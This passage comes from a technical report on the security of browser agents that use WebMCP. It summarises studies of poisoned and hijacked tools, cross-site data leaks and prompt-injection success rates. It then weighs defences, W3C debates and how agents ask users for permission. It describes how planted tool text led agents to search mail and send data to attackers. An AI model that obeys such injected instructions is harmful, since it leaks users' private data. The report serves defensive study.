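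| New tool, neutral name and description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| New tool, plausible business name | 55% | 50% | 12% | 39% | 83% |
| Description marked as official policy | 18% | 0% | 32% | 17% | 65% |
| Read-only hint | 10% | 8% | 0% | 6% | 83% |
| Description as a prerequisite | 8% | 30% | 0% | 13% | 82% |

Hijacking almost always worked because the agent had no real tool left to choose. Newer models did little better than the much older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against which both types of hijacking succeeded in every run. Fewer than one task in five was completed, so the user might notice that something had gone wrong. Lee and colleagues attribute the low completion rate to their fake tools, which disrupted the first step. A more careful attacker could return a plausible result and let the agent carry on.

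Framing succeeded less often but was harder to notice. When the description contained an instruction, the attack succeeded in 59% of runs on average, and the agent finished the user's task in 81%. A user who received the finished sales report would have little reason to suspect that a copy had also been sent to someone else's server.

The only trial count in the study is for the long description, which Claude resisted in all 40 runs. The other rates in the table are also consistent with 40 runs, so each model probably had 40 runs per attack, or 10 per task. With 40 runs, Claude's 38% could easily be 25% or 50% in a larger test, but the difference between hijacking and the weaker forms of framing is too large to be due to chance.

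Attacks also worked better when the tool appeared or was replaced earlier. Instructions in a tool's description succeeded 82% of the time if the tool appeared before the agent had any sensitive data, but 28% if it appeared just before the last step. In a separate hijacking test, replacing the tool before the agent started always worked, but replacing it after the agent had fetched its first list never did. That failure is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the replacement happened during the session.

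Another test examined the parts of a tool's definition one at a time. An instruction in the description succeeded in 93% of runs and a read-only hint in 87%, while descriptions of the inputs influenced only Gemini. The hint's rate is far above the 6% in the main experiment, but the hint may not have caused the whole effect, because the tool was called `audit_logger` and the neutral comparison tool had a different name. The rates for individual models are all multiples of 20%, which is consistent with as few as five runs per model.

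Lee and colleagues then tested two defences. The defence against hijacking recorded the origin of each tool at registration and rejected later tools with the same name from a different origin. The defence against framing intercepted calls to third-party tools and limited the fields those tools could receive. Each defence reduced the success rate of its class of attack to 0%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. The agents still called the attacker's tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker. The second defence is encouraging because it doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack.

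The first defence would be harder to build into a browser. A browser gives every script in a page the page's own origin, even if the file came from an advertising company. Lee and colleagues simulated separate origins in a program between the agent and the page, so a browser would need another way to tell the scripts apart. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026), for example, proposes that the browser manage tool ownership through certificates, and also warns that tools in a single-page app can outlast the view they belong to. The description of the first defence also leaves out how the browser would reject a fake tool that registers first.

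A malicious script in a page can read that page and send out its contents without an agent. Poisoned tools become more useful to the attacker when the agent has other sites open, because the script could then receive data from those sites, which it can't read directly. The study didn't test this. It also used a polyfill in place of Chrome's own implementation, so some of the attacks may work differently in Chrome.

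### Leaks with no attacker

An agent can also put data in the wrong place when nobody has planted instructions for it to follow. Dominic Farolino gives the example of a social security number on a pizza site. A more likely case is an agent that fills in a delivery form from an e-mail and copies the whole message into the notes field, including the sender's phone number and family news.

Wang and colleagues tested this kind of leak in BrowserOS, an open-source agent browser. They embedded a page with private data, such as an inbox or an insurance account, in a page from another site. The user asked the agent to summarise everything on the page and write the summary in a text box on the outer site. With each of three models, private data reached the outer site in every run.

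The 100% rate overstates the practical risk, because the user asked for a summary of the whole page and mail services usually forbid other sites from embedding their pages. Still, the result shows that none of the models treated the frame's boundary as a reason to leave something out. The researchers saw no leaks when the agent visited the two pages one after the other, with no planted instructions. But their test looked for exact matches with particular private details, so it could have missed a leak in different words.

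A tool with unnecessary required inputs makes an agent more likely to carry data from one site to another by mistake. If a ferry company's booking tool requires a date of birth for every passenger, the agent has to find one, and it may take the first plausible date from another tab. The company may have copied the field from an old form without thinking about agents. Google advises agent developers to include personal data in a call only when the tool strictly needs it, but the agent often has only the site's own description to judge what the tool needs.

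### How often do injections succeed?

Published success rates for prompt injection range from zero to almost 100%. Much of the variation comes from how many attempts the attacker gets and whether they can adapt the attack after each failure.

The best evidence on leaks between sites comes from Wang and colleagues. In their main test, an agent first handled private information on one site, such as a bank or a calendar, and then did an ordinary task on another, where the attacker had planted instructions. In the two commercial browsers, they ran each of the 50 site combinations three times per model, with one handwritten injection per run. Their published counts add up to 99 leaks in 150 runs for ChatGPT Atlas with GPT-5.5, and 92 to 100 in 150 for Perplexity's Comet, depending on the model.

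Leaks were most common on imitations of Google Forms, where the attacker controlled the whole form. Injections in Reddit comments were often less effective. BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked data from a human-resources portal to Reddit in 3% of runs, but the rate rose to 49% when the researchers had another model repeatedly revise the injection.

Anthropic publishes the most detailed injection figures of any developer. VentureBeat compared the documents for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 and Meta's models, and found injection results for browser use only in Anthropic's. OpenAI reported a single score for known attacks on its connectors, and Google reported no injection results. These gaps make it difficult to compare browser agents from their makers' own tests.

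In Anthropic's latest results, prompt injection attacks against Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is for Anthropic's own software and may not apply to another company's agent that uses the same model. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from a benchmark that isn't limited to browsers. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

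| Agent or model | Setting | Attack budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | Leak to another site | One handwritten injection | 66% |
| Comet | Leak to another site | One handwritten injection | 61–67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Chrome extension, with safeguards | Adaptive, 100 attempts per environment | 1.4% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 attempt | 17.8% |
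| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General injection benchmark | 1 attempt | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General injection benchmark | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General injection benchmark | 15 attempts | 20.0% |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from its February 2026 system card, as reported by VentureBeat, and show how much persistence can matter. For Opus 4.5, the success rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or over a series of attempts. Anthropic reported that 1.4% of all attempts against its Chrome extension succeeded. On a different benchmark, covered in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers got through to the same model 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with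 100. The 63% is the chance that at least one of the 100 attempts would work. If an attacker made 100 independent attempts with a 1.4% chance each, at least one would succeed about three times in four.

Agents that call tools can be more exposed than agents that only read. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several general agent frameworks in copies of services such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal. An automated attacker developed the injections against a stand-in agent, and people then reviewed them. The most resistant framework, Claude Code, failed in about 25% of attacks, and Google's failed in 55.7% of the indirect ones. Injections in tools succeeded more often than injections in surrounding content such as e-mails, perhaps because the agents treated tool definitions as part of their own instructions. Mail, chat and calendar services were the most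 vulnerable, and a multi-tab agent is likely to have at least one of them open.

Opus 5 was released after both Wang's and Chen's tests, so the high attack success rates they found may not apply to it. But even an attack that rarely succeeds can be worthwhile, because one piece of text can reach many agents. A planted review that works 0.2% of the time would succeed about 20 times in 10,000 visits. An unattended agent that checks the same shops every night also gives the attacker a new attempt each time, with no one watching to notice the failed ones.

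## What can contain an agent that works across several sites?

No single defence can contain an agent that works across several sites, because its job often requires it to carry data from one site to another. The most dependable defences remove access that the task doesn't need, such as access to a mailbox the agent has finished reading. Defences that rely on a model to recognise an attack also help, but a persistent attacker can often get past them.

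### Controls in the page

A site can limit which documents register tools on its pages and which other pages can see those tools, but not what an agent does with the text it has read.

On 7 August 2026, Chrome for Developers listed origin isolation as a condition for using WebMCP. An old browser feature, `document.domain`, lets pages on two subdomains, such as `www.shop.example` and `pay.shop.example`, act as one origin. If a page used it after registering a tool, the agent could have the wrong origin for that tool, so WebMCP was unavailable on pages with the feature enabled. Google had dropped this passage from its documentation by 7 October. The rule may still apply, because Web Platform Tests includes a test that passes only if the browser does not register form-based tools on such pages.

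The `tools` permissions policy controls which frames on a page can register tools. By default, only the main page and frames from the same origin can. A shop that embeds a delivery company's map has to add `allow="tools"` to the frame before the map can register any. A site that doesn't use WebMCP can turn it off for the whole page by sending the header `Permissions-Policy: tools=()`, which also keeps a malicious script from registering tools there. The policy has no effect on other tabs, since each tab has its own main page.

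The `exposedTo` option lists the other origins that may see a tool when one site embeds the other. In one of the Web Platform Tests, a frame exposes a tool to a second frame, and the page that contains them both must not see it. Google (2026) advises sites to share a tool, even a read-only one, only with origins they would give the data to directly, because a tool such as `getFavoriteProducts` reveals something about the user. But the list only restricts pages. The browser's agent can still see the tool, so a bank can't use `exposedTo` to hide its tools from an agent that also has an unfamiliar shop open.

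None of these controls depends on a visible window, so they should work the same way in headless Chrome. A polyfill can only imitate them, and an outside program that connects through the DevTools Protocol doesn't need to be on the `exposedTo` list.

They also can't separate scripts within one page, so an advertising script that the shop loads directly can register tools as the shop. The community group had this problem, issue 159, on its agenda on 16 April, according to the minutes (W3C, 2026).

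### Limits on origins in the browser

A browser can also limit which sites its agent uses during a task. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes Google's design for Gemini in Chrome. For each task, the browser keeps a list of origins the agent may read and a list of origins where it may also click and type. A separate component determines which origins are relevant. It receives no web content, so text planted on a page can't directly cause it to add a site.

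If a shop's page contains an advertisement from an origin that isn't on either list, the model doesn't see it, so any instructions in it are harmless even if the model wouldn't have recognised them. Chrome also checks a new origin for relevance before opening it. It restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones, which should stop an agent from leaking stolen data in a web address.

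The first version tracked only the origins where the agent may act. Google (2026) gave other developers similar advice in June but didn't mention whether Chrome had added the second list.

The lists can't stop a leak between two sites that both belong to the task. Under Google's design, data from any site the agent may read can go to any site where it may act. If the user wants a quote from a shop, the agent has to be allowed to act on the shop's site.

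Chrome uses a second model, the User Alignment Critic, to check each action the main model proposes. The critic receives a description of the action, but not the unfiltered page content, and checks whether the action serves the user's goal. If it rejects the action, the main model gets feedback and tries again. After repeated rejections, the agent can return control to the user. In an unattended run nobody is there to take over, so the task should end.

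It is difficult to decide how much the critic should see. Google advises developers to have a critic compare a tool's name and arguments with the user's request. A critic that reads the arguments can detect a bank message in a request for a lamp quote, but the arguments may also contain text an attacker wrote to mislead it. A critic that doesn't read them would miss the bank message, because the call would look like an ordinary request for a quote.

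Chrome also scans each page for planted instructions while the agent works. Parker acknowledges the scanner can't catch everything, and describes automated attacks Google uses to test the whole system. He gives no success rates for those attacks, so it is hard to tell how much protection the layers add.

All of this belongs to Chrome's own agent. A developer who starts headless Chrome with Puppeteer gets the same-origin policy but has to build the origin lists and the critic. A basic limit on tool calls takes only a few lines:

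```js
const mayReceiveData = new Set(['https://lamps.example']);

async function callTool(tool, input) {
  const origin = new URL(tool.frame.url()).origin;
  if (!mayReceiveData.has(origin)) {
    throw new Error(`This task may not send data to ${origin}`);
  }
  return tool.execute(input);
}
```

The function also covers read-only tools, because their inputs reach the site too. The model must have no other way to call tools, and the program needs similar checks for clicks, typing and navigation.

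### Checks inside the agent

Google's June advice is for developers whose agents run in browser extensions or embedded frames. Most of it applies equally to headless agents, because the checks run in the agent's own program.

One recommendation is to reject any tool response above a set length. Google separately suggests that sites keep descriptions to 500 characters and each response to 1,500. A limit prevents an attacker from flooding the model with text, but it doesn't block short malicious instructions, such as a single sentence telling the agent to search the user's mail.

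Another technique, spotlighting, marks untrusted text so that the model treats it as data. The simplest way is to put tags around the text. An attacker who guesses the closing tag can include it in the planted text and make the rest look trustworthy. Agent-browser's markers contain a random value that makes them hard to guess, but its documentation warns that they only indicate where the text came from and are not a security boundary.

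When the risk is higher, Google recommends Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. An attacker can't break out of encoded text with a fake tag. Google estimates that encoding uses about 33% more tokens, but the real increase is probably larger, because models split encoded text into shorter pieces than ordinary words. The model also has to decode the text to use it, and may then follow an instruction in it.

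A classifier can scan tool descriptions before the first call and each response before the agent's model reads it. If the classifier finds an injection, the program returns an error instead of the response. Like spotlighting, this works only some of the time, so Google recommends combining such measures with fixed rules, such as a limit on origins.

A stricter design keeps untrusted text away from the model that calls tools. A quarantined model, which can't call any tools, reads the shop's response and fills in a small form with, say, a price and a product number. The program checks that the price is a number and passes on only those values. An attacker can still supply a wrong price, but can't use that field to pass on an instruction, such as one to search the user's mail. The design works with or without a browser window. Its main drawback is that the agent loses any information that has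 no field in the form, such as a note that the lamp comes without a plug. Adding a free-text field for notes would let instructions through again.

### WebMCP-Phalanx

*WebMCP-Phalanx* (August 2026) combines a quarantined model with changes to the browser. It addresses malicious scripts that a page has loaded, such as a compromised advertising component, but not malicious browser extensions.

The first layer is in the browser. When a script registers a tool, the browser gives the script a secret handle, and only a script with that handle can remove or replace the tool. The browser also removes old tools when a single-page app switches to another view. While a tool runs, the browser compares the tool's network requests and page changes with what the site declared.

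These checks produce a green, yellow or red label. The agent can use green tools directly. The system lightly checks the text of yellow tools and quarantines or blocks red ones. A supposedly read-only tool that makes a network request turns red. This rule seems too strict, since a legitimate ferry search has to contact the ferry company's server. The rule also acts too late to stop the first leak, because the browser detects the request only after the tool has made it.

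In the second layer, a quarantined model examines suspicious descriptions, input schemas and responses. If it finds nothing wrong, it passes the text on to a privileged model, which can call tools. This is less strict than passing on only a price, because the privileged model still reads what an outsider wrote.

In the ownership tests, a malicious script removed or overwrote a legitimate tool in 20 of 20 runs when the handles were absent. With the handles, both attacks failed every time. The browser refuses the request, so the result doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

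But handles don't help if the malicious script registers its fake tool first, as in the poisoning study by Lee and colleagues, because the script then owns the name and has a valid handle for it. A script can also lose its protection by leaking its handle. The labels don't distinguish the shop's script from the advertiser's either, because both have the same origin. *WebMCP-Phalanx* proposes that browsers record which script registered each tool and that sites declare which scripts they trust, but it doesn't test these proposals.

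The injection experiments tested a separate problem, instructions hidden in a tool's text. The table shows how many of 80 attacks succeeded in each case.

| Defence | Instructions in the description | Instructions in the response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 42 |
| Browser labels only | 71 | 38 |
| Labels, and a rule that strips the text unread | 25 | 2 |
| Labels, and a quarantined model that reads the text | 0 | 2 |

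Browser labels made almost no difference, because the malicious tools had valid handles. Stripping a tool's description left its name, and sometimes the agent called the tool because of the name alone. In a further test, attacks against the stripping rule never succeeded when the name was unrelated to the task, but succeeded 70% of the time when it sounded like an essential step. The quarantined model stopped every attack in that test, but failed twice in the main test. Both times, the agent had called the malicious tool because of its name, before the response containing the instructions arrived.

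These attackers used fixed texts. When an attacker knew the quarantined model's prompt and could see whether each attempt worked, 15 of 16 malicious descriptions got through, typically after one rewrite. The attacker moved the instruction into the tool's name, and the agent called the tool before the inspection had finished. *WebMCP-Phalanx* suggests holding back every call until the system has checked all the tools' names and descriptions, which is sensible but untested.

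The defence may also stop agents from completing some tasks. Agents completed 56 of 80 tasks when under attack with the full defence, compared with 61 of 80 with no attack and no defence. The difference isn't statistically significant, but a test of this size could easily miss a drop of ten percentage points.

In another experiment, a tool on one page returned instructions for a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to a second page. The attack succeeded in 80% of runs without a defence, and in 70% when the browser removed the tool during the move, because the instructions were still in the model's history. In some other runs, the agent stopped and asked the user to confirm the invented transfer. The attack's success rate fell to 0% when the system also stopped trusting the text left in that history. Closing a site's tab therefore doesn't undo the effect of what the agent has read there.

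The tests used a polyfill in a real browser, and the browser layer would need support from browser makers to be secure. A developer can build the second layer today, including for a headless agent. The full design also includes asking the user about red tools, but the study didn't test this step, and it can't help when nobody is there to answer.

### Profiles, machines and networks

Before the agent opens a page, a developer can also limit what it can reach. These limits hold even if an attacker has completely misled the model.

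Separate browser profiles limit which accounts an attack can reach, but if one model controls both a mail profile and a shop profile, text from both still ends up in that model's history. To separate the sites properly, the developer needs two agents with separate histories and a narrow way to pass results between them, such as a form with one field for the product's name.

Many tasks don't need a login. An agent that compares public prices in a logged-out session has no account to misuse, though it can still report a wrong price or reveal what the user is looking for. But the user loses member discounts, saved addresses and anything else that requires logging in.

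The developer can run the agent on a disposable machine, usually a virtual machine or container, and delete it after the task. This protects the user's files if a page takes over an unpatched browser, and the deletion removes anything a site has installed there, such as a service worker. It doesn't protect a login that the developer has copied onto the machine, because an attacker can use the session or steal its cookies before the deletion. A cloud machine may also have access to the company's internal network, and the developer should block that access. The agent-browser documentation points out that a domain limit in the agent's tool doesn't replace a separate machine.

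Network limits apply to scripts in the page as well as to the agent. A proxy outside the browser can allow connections to a short list of hosts and refuse the rest. In the poisoning study, a list that left out the attacker's server would have kept the stolen data from reaching that server. The list should contain exact host names, because a rule that allows every subdomain also allows lookups that carry stolen data in the subdomain name. The list takes work to maintain, since a shop may load its images, payment form and fraud checks from a dozen other companies. It also can't stop the agent from giving data to the shop itself.

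A disposable headless browser usually holds fewer secrets than the user's own browser but is harder to watch. For public information, the disposable browser is the better choice, because there is little to steal and watching would add little. For a task that needs several accounts, copying all the logins to a remote machine removes most of the disposable browser's advantage and makes the agent harder to supervise. The user's own browser is then more reasonable if the user stays to watch, although watching won't catch every leak.

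### The mail and the shop again

In the previous section's example, the user wanted the price of a lamp that a friend had recommended by e-mail. The shop had planted text that led the agent to search the user's mail again and send the shop an e-mail the user had received from their bank.

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Origin isolation, permissions policy, `exposedTo` | None, because each site uses its own tools in its own tab | None |
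| Origin lists that allow tool calls on both sites | None | None |
| Origin lists that allow tool calls only on the shop | Block the second mail search | The user has to open the friend's message |
| A critic that sees the arguments | Probably rejects the second search | Some legitimate searches |
| A quarantined model that passes on only prices and product numbers | Keeps the planted text from the model that calls tools | Details that have no field |
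| A session without the mail login | Leaves the agent no mail to search | The user has to name the lamp |
| A disposable machine with both logins | None | None |
| A network list that includes the shop | None | Possibly parts of the shop's page |

A session without the mail login is the simplest of these options to build, and it is certain to stop this attack. But without that login the agent can't find the lamp in the user's mail, which was half of what the user asked for.

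A better compromise for this task is to finish with the mail before visiting the shop's site. One agent searches the mail and returns only the lamp's name. The program then closes the mail session and starts a second agent with an empty history, which has only that name and the shop's tools. Whatever instructions the shop's text contains, the second agent has no mail to search or leak. If the shop needs something else from the mail, such as an old order number, the agent has to ask the user.

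This arrangement also helps against the reverse attack, in which a stranger's e-mail tells the agent to order something, because the second agent never reads the e-mail. The stranger might still get the first agent to return the wrong lamp, so the second agent should be able to request a quote but not to buy.

Splitting the task is harder when the agent has to go back and forth between sites. An agent that plans a trip from a mailbox, a calendar and several hotel sites may find a cheap room, check the calendar, and then have to search for other dates. Each step would need another narrow form, and the developer can't predict all of them. For these tasks, the user probably has to accept more risk or do more of the work.

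### Who should fix these problems?

Most of these defences are outside WebMCP, and people at the W3C disagree about what that means for the API's release. Experts discussed the wider problem in a November 2025 session, recorded in W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025). In Chromium's *Ready for Developer Testing* (2026), Johann Hofmann, who co-chaired the session, replied in February 2026 to a developer's concerns about Chrome's preview. He agreed that there was a lot to get right and stressed that the preview was an early prototype, not an intent to ship.

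Dominic Farolino argued at the W3C Technical Architecture Group's August meeting that agent security belongs at a different layer, according to the minutes. He said that an agent can read a user's mail and type personal details into the wrong site through ordinary forms, and no web API can stop it. If the W3C tied the problem to WebMCP and the proposal then failed, the problem would remain. He said the W3C's security interest group was sympathetic to this view. He added that the API's designers could still help agents behave safely, but could not solve the problem at their layer.

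Matthew Atkinson accepted that agents already carry these risks, but thought that adding WebMCP to the web would in effect add agentic AI to it. He thought a new feature should improve on the current situation, and that one with unresolved security and privacy problems would make it worse. In July he had warned that approval would standardise security and privacy holes "for which there is no known solution", although he wanted to work with the designers. Lola Odelola agreed in August, arguing that users come before website authors and that the W3C shouldn't standardise an industry practice just because it exists.

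Farolino is right that delaying WebMCP wouldn't prevent the theft in the lamp example, which would also work by clicking. But his argument doesn't cover security holes that the API itself creates. A malicious script can replace a page's registered tools, and an agent can't reliably find out which script registered them. The specification could require the browser to record this. It would be reasonable to hold back a general release until the designers have dealt with that problem, without waiting for a complete solution to prompt injection.

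On 20 August, Farolino told the community group that people unfamiliar with WebMCP confuse it with other features when they raise concerns about the same-origin policy and mixing data across tabs. He was working with W3C's threat-modelling experts to clarify the differences, and they had a first draft of their analysis, according to minutes published by W3C. The privacy reviewers had not yet officially responded.

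In September, Marcos Cáceres told the Architecture Group that WebMCP still lacked a permissions layer and that its designers knew this. At the same meeting, Odelola pointed to several issues opened in the WebMCP project by Nick Doty, identified in the minutes as chair of the W3C's privacy interest group. She singled out issue 313, which she described as an objection that the designers have provided no mitigations for some of the security and privacy problems. The public record of the Architecture Group's review contains no answer from the designers.

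W3C TAG has left security and privacy to its separate document on agentic browsing, and the interim comment of 26 October doesn't list prompt injection or leaks between sites among its concerns. That separation partly follows Farolino's division between the API and the agent, but the TAG also considers those concerns relevant to WebMCP.

The Architecture Group's advice isn't binding on browser makers. In the notice for its trial, Chromium promised to request the group's review before shipping, but it didn't promise to wait for the result. According to the WebDX Community Group's *document.modelContext*, the API in its current form is very unlikely to become Baseline, the label for features that work in all the major browsers, because at least one browser maker opposes it. Google could still release it in Chrome.

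## Who gives permission when the user is looking elsewhere?

A user who is busy in another tab can give an agent permission either before the task starts or when the agent interrupts to ask. The WebMCP draft has no finished mechanism for either, so the company that builds the agent decides when to ask and what happens if nobody answers.

### Sites, tools, actions and flows

Permission can cover a whole site, one of its tools, a single action, or the flow of data from one site to another. Suppose a user asks an agent to check that they have enough money in the bank for a weekend away, and then to book a pitch at a campsite.

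| Level | What the agent might ask | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Site | May I use camp.example? | Which of the site's tools the agent calls |
| Tool | May I use `book_pitch`? | The dates and the price |
| Single action | May I book pitch 14 for two nights at €62? | Which personal details go into the booking |
| Flow of data | May I send camp.example the phone number from your mail? | What the campsite does with the number later |

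ChatGPT's desktop app asks for permission site by site, and OpenAI says users review each request before ChatGPT continues. Permission for a single tool is narrower, but a site can change what a tool does without changing its name.

Permission to use the bank's site and the campsite's site doesn't include permission to carry data between them. For example, the agent might write the user's bank balance in the booking tool's field for messages to the owner. The user allowed the agent to read the balance and fill in the booking, but was never asked about sending the balance to the campsite and would almost certainly have refused.

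The number of possible data flows also grows faster than the number of sites. With *n* sites there are *n* site permissions but *n*(*n* − 1) possible flows from one site to another, so five sites have 5 permissions and 20 flows. Users are unlikely to answer 20 permission questions before booking a campsite, so it makes more sense to ask when private data is about to move between sites, and to show the user the exact text being sent.

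To do that, the agent's program has to track where the text came from. It can search each tool call for passages the model has read on other sites, but it will miss a balance of €4,812 that the model has reworded as "nearly five thousand euros". A stricter program would treat anything the agent sends after reading the bank's page as possible bank data. A post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project quotes a similar suggestion from a reader of Simon Willison's newsletter. Once a session has taken in untrusted content, the program would block any action that could send data out, or ask a person first. This would catch reworded data too, but it would interrupt an ordinary shopping trip with many requests for approval.

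### Asking from inside a tool

The August 2025 proposal by Walderman and colleagues included a function, `requestUserInteraction`, that lets a tool pause and ask the user something. Their example is a tool that buys a product. This shorter version works in the same way:

```js
async function buyTent({ productId }, agent) {
  const approved = await agent.requestUserInteraction(
    async () => confirm(`Order item ${productId}?`)
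  );
  if (!approved) throw new Error('The user declined.');
  await placeOrder(productId);
  return 'Order placed.';
}
```

The agent calls the tool with a product number. The page then shows a dialog, and the tool places the order only if the user clicks OK. In February, Brosset (2026) described the function as a way to stop an agent from completing a purchase without asking.

An honest site can use a dialog to ask the user for permission, but the page controls whether the dialog appears and what it says. A dishonest shop can leave it out, and even the example in the proposal shows the product's number but not its price.

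The dialog also doesn't prove that a person answered. A program that controls the browser can answer it with one line of Puppeteer:

```js
tab.on('dialog', dialog => dialog.accept());
```

Developers use lines like this because an unanswered dialog can freeze an automated run. With this line, `confirm` returns `true`, and the shop receives the order even though nobody has seen the dialog.

In June 2026, Brandon Walderman proposed a replacement called `requestUserInput` in *Replace requestUserInteraction with requestUserInput* (bwalderman, 2026). It has three modes. In interactive mode, the page shows its own dialog, as in the purchase example. In form mode, the page passes a question to the agent, which can display it wherever the user is, such as in a chat window. In URL mode, the agent gives the user a web address to open for a sensitive step such as a payment.

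The form and URL modes come from MCP, where a backend server has no page on which to ask anything. MCP calls this kind of request elicitation. Under the specification of the Model Context Protocol (2025), a request to approve the tent might look like this:

```json
{
  "method": "elicitation/create",
  "params": {
    "mode": "form",
    "message": "Order one Ridge 2 tent for €175?",
    "requestedSchema": {
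      "type": "object",
      "properties": { "approve": { "type": "boolean" } },
      "required": ["approve"]
    }
  }
}
```

The user can accept, decline or dismiss the request, so a program can distinguish a refusal from a closed window. The specification also allows a request to include default values, which programs that support them should fill in beforehand. This is risky for approvals, because a site could present the question with "approve" already ticked.

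On 11 June the community group agreed to specify interactive mode first and keep discussing the other two, according to minutes published by W3C. Interactive mode is the least useful of the three to someone who is looking elsewhere, because the question appears in the page. Walderman said URL mode would help when the browser runs on a server and the user is following in a chat app on a phone. Alex Nahas added that elicitation lets people enter passwords without putting them in the agent's context. URL mode protects passwords better than form mode, in which the agent's program can access the answer even if the model can't.

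Dominic Farolino doubted that web pages need form mode. He argued that MCP needs it because MCP tools have no HTML forms, whereas a web page already has them, and a tool can also send the tab to another page. He did see value in having the user complete some steps outside the space where the agent operates. But the browser can't always detect that an agent is controlling it, so it may be unable to determine where to send a question.

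The matter is still unresolved. Farolino agreed in June to remove the old interface from the specification until the group had a replacement. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's explainer lists user prompting as an open question, tracked in issues 50 and 165, and doesn't settle whether a request should go through the agent or the browser's own dialog. Yet on 1 September Google still told site developers that the draft included `requestUserInteraction`. A shop that needs a reliable confirmation shouldn't build it on either function yet.

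### When nobody can see the question

If the tab is hidden or the browser has no window, the agent's program can wait, notify the user, give up after a time, refuse the action, or let somebody else answer. The right choice depends on the request and on whether the user is nearby. These would be sensible defaults:

| Request | User is in another tab | Nobody is watching |
|---|---|---|
| Read a public price | Continue | Continue |
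| Send a phone number to a new site | Notify and wait | Refuse, unless the user allowed it beforehand |
| Pay | Notify and wait while the price holds | Save the order and send the user a link |
| Enter a code from the user's phone | Notify and wait | Skip this site and carry on with the others |

Waiting for the user's answer is harmless only while the offer stays the same. If the campsite holds a pitch for 15 minutes and the user says yes after two hours, the user has accepted an offer that no longer exists. The program should attach the price and an expiry time to each question, and ask again if the price has changed or the time has passed.

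A notification has to reach the user and contain enough information for them to decide. In May, Nahas described users who are present but direct the agent from outside the browser, for example from a desktop assistant or a command line. Farolino asked whether the existing function would be enough if the agent's software connected to something like the chat service Discord. Walderman replied that the function carried too little information for the agent to know what to display, according to W3C. The agent's program should take the site, action and price from the call itself rather than from the page's own summary, because a dishonest page could describe a payment as a "free reservation".

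When the time runs out, the program should treat silence as a refusal and cancel the pending call. If the developer knows a run will be unattended, it is often simpler to leave out every tool that spends money or sends messages. The agent then can't get stuck waiting for permission. But it also can't finish tasks that need those tools, so this suits research and preparation better than purchases.

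Letting the operator answer a permission request is reasonable only if the operator has authority over the account. An office manager can approve an order for printer paper that an agent places on the company's account. A company that runs agents for the public has no authority over a customer's bank account, and it may also benefit from finishing as many tasks as possible. A second AI model can check whether the request fits the task, but its approval doesn't replace the user's permission.

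The specification leaves most of this to the agent's maker, who chooses whom to ask, through which channel and for how long. It does define hints that a site can use to describe its tools. In December 2025, Johann Hofmann suggested that the specification could at least require consent for certain actions. He noted that web specifications don't prescribe a particular dialog, according to W3C. Walderman accepted that anyone controlling a browser through the DevTools Protocol could bypass such a rule, but thought it would still protect the great majority of people, who use an ordinary browser.

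If both the site and the agent had to ask for permission, the user would have to approve the same booking twice. In May, Victor Huang objected to pushing sites towards their own dialogs when the user may already have made the decision with the agent. Mozilla's Benjamin VanderSloot wanted a guarantee that the user always sees a request made during a call, but worried that an abusive site could pester people with requests. If the browser shows the site's wording in a browser dialog, the site can also put a misleading message somewhere that looks trustworthy.

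The agent is better placed than the site to ask the user for permission, since it can reach the user outside the page and can compare the tool call with the user's original request. The site still needs its own check on large payments.

### Why a read-only hint is weak grounds for skipping approval

Agents could interrupt users far less often if they asked permission only for tools that change something. Google advises agent developers to assume that a tool makes changes unless its description or read-only hint clearly indicates otherwise. This cautious default is sensible, but the exception lets a site prevent the permission request by adding the one-word read-only hint to its code.

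MCP has had the same hint since March 2025, and its developers argued about this problem before adopting it. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a program could use a flag it can't trust. Basil Hosmer thought programs should ignore all such hints from untrusted servers. According to the Model Context Protocol post, the specification requires programs to treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This works tolerably for backend servers because someone has to choose and add them. But a browser agent can follow a link to an unknown shop, so the web version of the hint deserves less trust.

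An accurate hint can also be a poor guide to risk, because a read-only search can still send private data to a shop. Tools that list calendar appointments or search mail are read-only too, but they put private data in the model's context, where a later call to another site could leak it. Their risk depends on what other tools the agent has, which a hint on one tool can't describe.

A hint that calls for more caution is safer to believe. Google now recommends `consequentialHint` for tools that do something serious or irreversible, such as booking travel or transferring money, so that the agent or browser can ask the user first. The agent's usual rules still apply if a dishonest site leaves the hint out, and if a site adds it unnecessarily, the user has to answer an extra question.

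The community group struggled to decide what such a hint should mean. In the May discussion, Hofmann preferred to mark whether an action is reversible. Drafting an e-mail is reversible and sending it is not, but he wasn't sure how to classify a calendar invitation sent to other people. The organiser can cancel the event, but the guests have already received the invitation. At the end of the meeting, the group agreed to collect use cases.

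Hofmann also said that the hints are not meant for the model. A program can apply them as fixed rules before the model sees the tools, for example by removing every tool without a read-only hint during a research task. This is a good use of the hint because it can only reduce what the agent can do. The program still has to control which data the remaining tools receive. GitHub's MCP server has a similar read-only mode, which about 17% of its users have enabled.

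### Shopify's checkout

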